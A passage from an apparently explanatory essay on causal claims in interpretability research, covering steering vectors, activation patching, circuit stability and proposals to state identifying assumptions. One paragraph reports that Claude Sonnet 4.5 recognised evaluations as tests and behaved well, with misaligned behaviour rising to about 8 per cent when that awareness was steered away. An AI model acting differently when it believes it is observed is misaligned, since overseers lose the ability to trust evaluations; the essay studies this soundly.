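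Replacing connections one at a time did not always select better circuits than gradients did. A second measure gives higher scores to circuits that support the correct answer more strongly. On this measure, selecting connections by replacement scored 2.30 for names in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for one gradient method. In Qwen-2.5, the gradient method scored higher, with 1.63 against 1.21 on names and 1.16 against 0.85 on multiple choice. This may be because replacing one connection at a time, like ablating one head at a time, misses connections that can substitute for each other.

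The benchmark also tests methods for locating a variable within an activation vector. In its first results, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the vector's ordinary coordinates, while methods trained with labels did better. One team in the shared task then made significant gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear maps. The nonlinear gains need checking on untrained networks, because Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps can succeed there too.

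### Directions that separate well but steer poorly

A direction can perfectly distinguish two kinds of activation even if intervening on it has little effect. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write each step under a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", where a "Code" step runs a program. They subtracted the average activation at the start of code headings from the average at the start of reasoning headings. Adding the resulting vector made the models run fewer programs. In Mistral-7B, the average number of programs run on mathematics problems fell from 3.90 to 0.56.

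For Llama-3.1-70B, they compared this vector with four others of the same length. Separation is the probability that a direction ranks a random pair of code and reasoning steps correctly, so 0.5 is chance. They measured steering on 200 held-out mathematics problems:

| Direction | Separation | Tool calls per problem after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Mean difference, adjusted for each coordinate's variability | 0.961 | 0.405 |
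| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |

The probe direction separated the steps perfectly but reduced tool calls by only 0.445 compared with a random direction, while the mean difference reduced them by 1.445. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the mean difference, because Chen and colleagues chose the layer based on how well that vector worked there.

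This can happen without confounding. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ = C + N and h₂ = N, where C is the concept (0 or 1) and N is unrelated variation (−1 or 1). The output is h₁ + h₂, so changing C from 0 to 1 raises it by 1.

| Direction | What it reads | Separation | Effect of adding a vector of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | C + N | 0.75 | 1 |
| Best separator, (1, −1)/√2 | C/√2 | 1 | 0 |

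The best separating direction uses h₂ to cancel the unrelated variation in h₁, which helps detect the concept. But adding that direction to the activations raises h₁ and lowers h₂ equally, so the output does not change. The mean difference detects the concept less accurately, but adding it changes the activations as the concept itself does.

Linear discriminant analysis also corrects for unrelated variation, which may be why it had so little effect in CausalGym. But ordinary probes did slightly better than differences in means in CausalGym, so the ranking in Chen and colleagues' study does not always hold.

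### Two edits that give the same answer

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared two interventions on a 7-billion-parameter model whose task they understood exactly. They trained the model to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They used average activations to find a 16-dimensional subspace that represented the bit, then flipped the bit in that subspace without changing the written text. On one version of the task, the model computed the next bit from the flipped value 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after similar edits in random subspaces.

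Shih and colleagues also checked that the edit had changed the stored state and not just the answer. If the edited bit is 0, a move that flips it should give 1, and a move that leaves it alone should give 0. An edit that only favoured the answer 1 would give 1 in both cases. When they changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed with it. The answer that fitted the actual move was 57 percentage points more common than the one that fitted the alternative.

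The other intervention was a function vector, a steering vector built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. It produced the target state on 64.3 per cent of held-out examples. The two interventions look fairly similar in their effects on behaviour, but the median cosine similarity between their changes to the activations was only 0.254. Between 5.7 and 13.4 per cent of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace.

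The steering vector may still have acted through that subspace. A random direction in this model's 3,584 dimensions would have only about 0.4 per cent of its squared length there. The steering change was also 2.19 times as large as the matching edit, so it moved the activation roughly 2.19 × 0.254 = 0.56 times as far along the edit's direction as the edit did. An edit of half the usual size reaches the midpoint between the two states' averages, so 0.56 could be enough to flip the bit. Applying the parts of the steering vector inside and outside the subspace separately would show which part produces the effect. Shih and colleagues note that later layers could convert the steering vector into the edit they had identified.

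### Finding the source of a disagreement

Confounding may explain why an observational estimate and the result of an edit differ by more than sampling error. If it does, better matching should bring the two closer, as adjusting for topic does in the toy network. Another test is to change the suspected confounder. For example, Chen and colleagues' vector might have detected the layout of the headings rather than the decision to use a tool. When they applied it in Llama-3.1-8B to prompts that required a format without those headings, it still removed 63.9 per cent of tool calls and barely changed accuracy. A vector from the second format removed only 15.5 per cent of calls in the first, so the format explains part of what that vector captured.

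The edit may instead have produced unnatural activations. In the variant of the toy network that adds 10 to Y when A exceeds 1 on a non-medical text, raising A from −0.5 to 1.5 on such a text raises Y by 12, or 6 per unit. The matched comparison gives 1 per unit. Raising A only to 0.5, a value that occurs on non-medical texts, also gives 1 per unit, so the two estimates agree when the edit stays within the natural range.

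Shih and colleagues tried smaller edits on two language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating English words into Spanish in Llama. The examples in the prompts had shuffled answers, and the function vector had to restore the correct task. For comparison, they replaced the last token's activation with its value from a correct prompt, at one layer and all later ones. The function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between correct and shuffled prompts.

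| Intervention, as a percentage of the reference effect | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full length | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector at natural length | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Correct activation at one layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |

Shih and colleagues conclude that successful steering need not recreate the activation the model naturally uses. But a linear response would also shrink when the vector is cut to its natural length, so the loss of effect alone does not show that the longer vector triggered an unusual pathway. In Qwen, the effect became about 78 times smaller when the vector became about 77 times shorter, as it would if the response were linear. In Llama, the effect became about 48 times smaller when the vector became 26 times shorter, which suggests a nonlinear response, although such small effects are hard to measure precisely. Effects per unit of change are therefore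 more informative here than total effects, and they are also what a regression estimates.

The two methods may also estimate different quantities. In ordinary runs, an activation at one layer may predict the correct answer well because the activations in other layers and at earlier tokens also fit that answer. Replacing the activation at only one layer leaves the shuffled examples at earlier tokens, where they can still affect later layers. In the table, continuing the same replacement through all later layers produces the whole reference effect. A researcher can test this explanation by changing the intervention to match the quantity that the observational estimate describes. If the two results then agree, both original results may have been correct estimates of different quantities.

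### Checks on difference-in-differences and instruments

It is unclear whether anyone has compared a difference-in-differences or instrumental variable estimate with an intervention on the same trained network. Lesci and colleagues did not check their estimates by retraining the Pythia models. Banaei and colleagues' experiment has nearly everything needed for such a check.

An analyst could estimate the effect of insertion from the treated model alone, using its earlier checkpoints and an unmatched collection of held-out texts. The analyst could then compare this estimate with the experimental one, which uses the control model and randomly chosen partners. This would follow LaLonde's design closely, because it keeps the treated group and replaces the randomised controls with whatever texts are available. Repeating the comparison with several collections would show how much the observational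 estimate depends on the choice of texts.

Lepperød and colleagues compared their instrumental-variable estimates with known connections, but only in simulated networks of spiking neurons. Kumaran and colleagues studied a language model's confidence but did not vary it separately from the steering, so their study does not provide an experimental benchmark either.

Researchers could run a cleaner test on an activation they can set exactly, such as one coordinate of an attention head's output. They would add a random nudge in an earlier layer, calculate the Wald ratio, and then change the coordinate directly on the same texts. A gap between the two results, like the one in the toy network, would suggest that part of the nudge's effect bypasses the coordinate.

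## Should interpretability papers state their identifying assumptions?

Economists have a name for the exclusion restriction and expect anyone who uses an instrument to defend it. Studies that edit activations also depend on assumptions, for example that a swap activates no dormant pathway, but their authors have no similar custom of listing them. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt this custom from econometrics without adopting its estimators. Under their proposal, the authors of a paper with a causal claim would:

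1. say in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about association
2. name the identification strategy, such as activation patching
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing each one
4. test at least one core assumption, or show how the conclusions change if it is false
5. explain what remains of the conclusion if the key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu want conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML to add these points to their submission checklists, and they supply templates for four families of methods.

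### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu mainly object that authors report validation in place of identification. Validation measures what happened when the researchers intervened, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers. Identification is the argument for why that result supports one mechanism and not another.

For example, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the circuit it uses to name a year later than the one in the prompt. One group of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections, and another produced one of 10. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of the examples, so they passed validation equally well. Their overlap (connections in both circuits divided by connections in either) was only 0.086, which works out at three shared connections.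 A researcher who found only one of these circuits could report its accuracy correctly but would have little reason to call it the mechanism.

The two circuits may not contradict each other, because the searches used different treatments. One replaced activations with their averages, and the other replaced them with values from a contrasting prompt. The searches also combined results across examples differently. If authors named the treatment, readers could at least tell which effect each search measured.

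Lin and Liu see the same problem with sparse autoencoders. Suppose turning up one feature makes a model write French legal text. Another autoencoder might have separate features for French and for law, and turning up both could have the same effect. These experiments would validate both descriptions without identifying which features are the model's own units. Leask and colleagues, whom Lin and Liu cite, trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one.

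### Circuits that change with the data

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much circuits depend on the sample of prompts. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the circuit search on each new sample. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72 per cent of their connections.

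New datasets from the same source as the original gave a higher overlap of 0.790. Part of the instability may therefore come from the resampling, since each resampled dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 per cent of the originals.

When the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small was measured on each prompt, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would give a standard error of 0.5 / √100, or 5 per cent of the mean. With a common gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which implies a standard error above 10 per cent with the same number of prompts. Circuit searches use these averages to decide whether to include each connection, so even small errors can add or remove connections near the cutoff.

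Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They point out that instability does not prove that the circuit is unidentifiable, because more data might settle which connections belong in it. Stability would not prove that the circuit is identified either, since the biased regression slope in the toy network would also be stable across large samples.

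### What the audits found

Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing to see how often authors disclose assumptions. None had a dedicated section on identifying assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation metric as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three did so with caveats. Makelov and colleagues' paper on dormant pathways and Canby and colleagues' paper on probing interventions kept them separate. Both are critiques of existing methods.

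Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, and a single coder judged them, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. Requiring a dedicated section is also a strict standard, since authors can explain an assumption where they use it.

In the second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. They found no dedicated sections either, but this was almost inevitable because abstracts almost never reveal whether a paper has one. The coders agreed on how much was disclosed for 57 per cent of the papers. Their kappa was 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), which implies that chance alone would have produced about 42 per cent agreement. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

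Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their position, because coders would have agreed about clear statements. But coders who read only abstracts could disagree about a paper whose main text is clear. Their logical argument supports the proposal better and does not depend on the counts: readers cannot evaluate a causal claim without knowing the conditions under which it follows from the evidence.

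### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues start from the wording of claims. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes association, intervention and counterfactuals, and in which evidence at one level does not justify claims at a higher one. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the levels look like this:

| Level | Claim | Evidence |
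|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in this layer predict refusal | A probe |
| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses | Edits, averaged over many prompts |
| Counterfactual | This change would have made the model refuse this prompt | The effect on that prompt, with a statement of what stays fixed |

Rerunning the prompt on a frozen network with a fully specified edit can answer the third kind of question. Claims of uniqueness are harder to establish. Joshi and colleagues note that patching can show that a component is sufficient to change an answer, but not that the answer requires it or that no other component could do the same. Readers can take a phrase such as "the refusal circuit" to imply both necessity and uniqueness.

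In a pilot study, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 186 claims from 50 papers, with human oversight. In 53.5 per cent of the claims it could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The share fell to 47.0 per cent without the cases that depended only on "the" or a conventional verb. When the same model labelled the claims again with a fixed prompt, it found this gap in 41.9 per cent.

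The categories are also unsettled. In the labelling instructions, "encodes" is a counterfactual claim, but in the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors, it is a claim of association. In the study, an author who followed the checklist could therefore be labelled as overclaiming. Joshi and colleagues say that the figures describe the field's vocabulary and are not evidence that its findings are unreliable.

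### Choosing the variables

Before stating any of these assumptions, a researcher has to decide what the variables are. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this point about medicine in 2016, using the question of whether obesity causes death. The answer depends on how someone's weight changes, because exercise, surgery and illness can affect survival differently, and researchers can't use a statistical method to decide which of these changes to ask about.

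Claims about concepts in language models raise the same difficulty. Suppose an edit to an attention head changes a model's answers to 100 questions as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
| False answers | 30 | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 10 | 40 |

The edit improved truthfulness by 20 percentage points if truthfulness means avoiding false statements, but reduced it by 10 if it means giving the true answer. Both results are accurate, so the claim that the head "controls truthfulness" is ambiguous. Authors can reduce this ambiguity by defining the variable in plain language, having people check a sample of the labels, and publishing the labelling instructions with the code.

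Researchers also still disagree about which internal units to use. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks and that much of the field misread the evidence for replacing them with extracted features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. This makes neurons a practical choice, but similar steering performance cannot show which units the model uses.

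The choice of variables is a judgement, but experiments can provide evidence against it. In the Alpaca study, for example, swaps succeeded far less often when the hypothesis was that the model stored the midpoint of the price range. A disclosure should therefore define the variables, a requirement that Lin and Liu's five points do not explicitly include.

### Formality, untestable assumptions and practical results

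Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill in an assumptions section as a formality, and they want reviewers to look for substantive content. Their templates could make this worse, because authors can copy them into a paper without thinking about the particular experiment.

Many of the assumptions also cannot be fully tested. To show that five heads in GPT-2 small are the only ones that can do a job, a researcher would have to rule out about 481 million other sets of five, as well as larger sets and other components. The proposal therefore lets authors state what finding would count against an assumption instead of testing it. This tells critics what evidence to look for but adds no support for the assumption.

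Pragmatic researchers prefer to judge methods by their results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations taught the team little about whether the features were useful. They learned more from testing the prediction that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data. That prediction turned out to be mostly false. They now recommend proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

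One of their examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This was a useful warning even without a full explanation of the mechanism. But treating 8 per cent as the rate for a model that does not suspect a test requires the exclusion restriction. If subtracting the vector also weakened the model's restraint directly, the figure would be too high.

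Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. Pragmatists therefore also need to state their assumption that the proxy tracks the goal.

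The practical work also increasingly includes causal questions. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved towards research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes investigating the root causes of specific cases of misbehaviour and explaining them to the public. A wrong explanation could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

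Authors who regard their work as engineering can avoid Lin and Liu's requirements by making only descriptive claims. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field as producing causal and falsifiable explanations. If that is the field's purpose, few authors could make only descriptive claims.

### What economists learned from stating assumptions

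In economics, explicit assumptions have made criticism more precise. Researchers who use difference-in-differences openly rely on parallel trends, so Roth could measure how often the usual tests miss a violation, and Rambachan and Roth could calculate how large a violation would overturn a result. Interpretability has few such calculations. For example, a patching study rarely includes an estimate of how active a dormant pathway would have to be to explain the study's result.

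Stating the assumptions did not make the estimates correct, however. Estimates conflicted across LaLonde's comparison groups even though the assumptions behind each method were familiar. A list of assumptions can also omit one that nobody has noticed. For example, the regression that economists used for staggered treatments had a problem with negative weights, which Callaway and Sant'Anna described.

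A respected design can also give a result more authority than its assumptions justify. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2016) praised instrumental variables and regression discontinuity but complained that political scientists had followed economists in over-interpreting them. Researchers could come to over-interpret activation patching in the same way if reviewers accept the method's name in place of an argument.

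### A disclosure for one patching study

Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of GPT-2 small is a useful test of the proposal because later researchers have examined the same task. Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find a circuit for completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, the task in Makelov and colleagues' experiments. Under the proposal, their abstract would present this as a causal claim, name patching as the strategy and say that the claim depends on assumptions. Lin and Liu sketch three, which lead to the following disclosure:

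| Assumption | What would count against it | What the claim becomes if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit includes every route by which the model finds the name | The model still finds the name after ablation of the whole circuit | The circuit is one of several routes |
| Patching activates no dormant pathway | The edit works through activations that ordinary sentences never produce | The components can control the answer but may not normally produce it |
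| The difference between the two names' raw scores captures the behaviour | The difference shrinks but the model still chooses the same name | The components influence the preference but may not decide the answer |

The third assumption matters in practice. One of Makelov and colleagues' swaps considerably weakened the model's preference for the correct name but rarely changed its answer. An author should therefore report both how much a swap shifts the preference and how often it changes the answer.

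Makelov and colleagues' work bears less directly on the second assumption. They found a dormant pathway when they swapped a learned direction within a feed-forward block, which does not show that patching whole attention heads activates one. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not engaging with this concern, but also say that Makelov and colleagues raised it a year after Wang and colleagues' paper. A required list of assumptions might have prompted the question earlier, although someone would still have had to think of it.

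Méloux and colleagues' results raise concern about the first assumption but don't test it directly. They studied the same kind of sentence as Wang and colleagues, and in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the overlap between circuits from different settings fell as low as 0.071. But those circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of examples, so they are weak evidence about a circuit that works well. A better test would repeat Wang and colleagues' search on resampled sentences and ablate each circuit it found. If the circuits differed but ablating any one of them made the model fail, the connections they shared would be the best candidates for a narrower claim.
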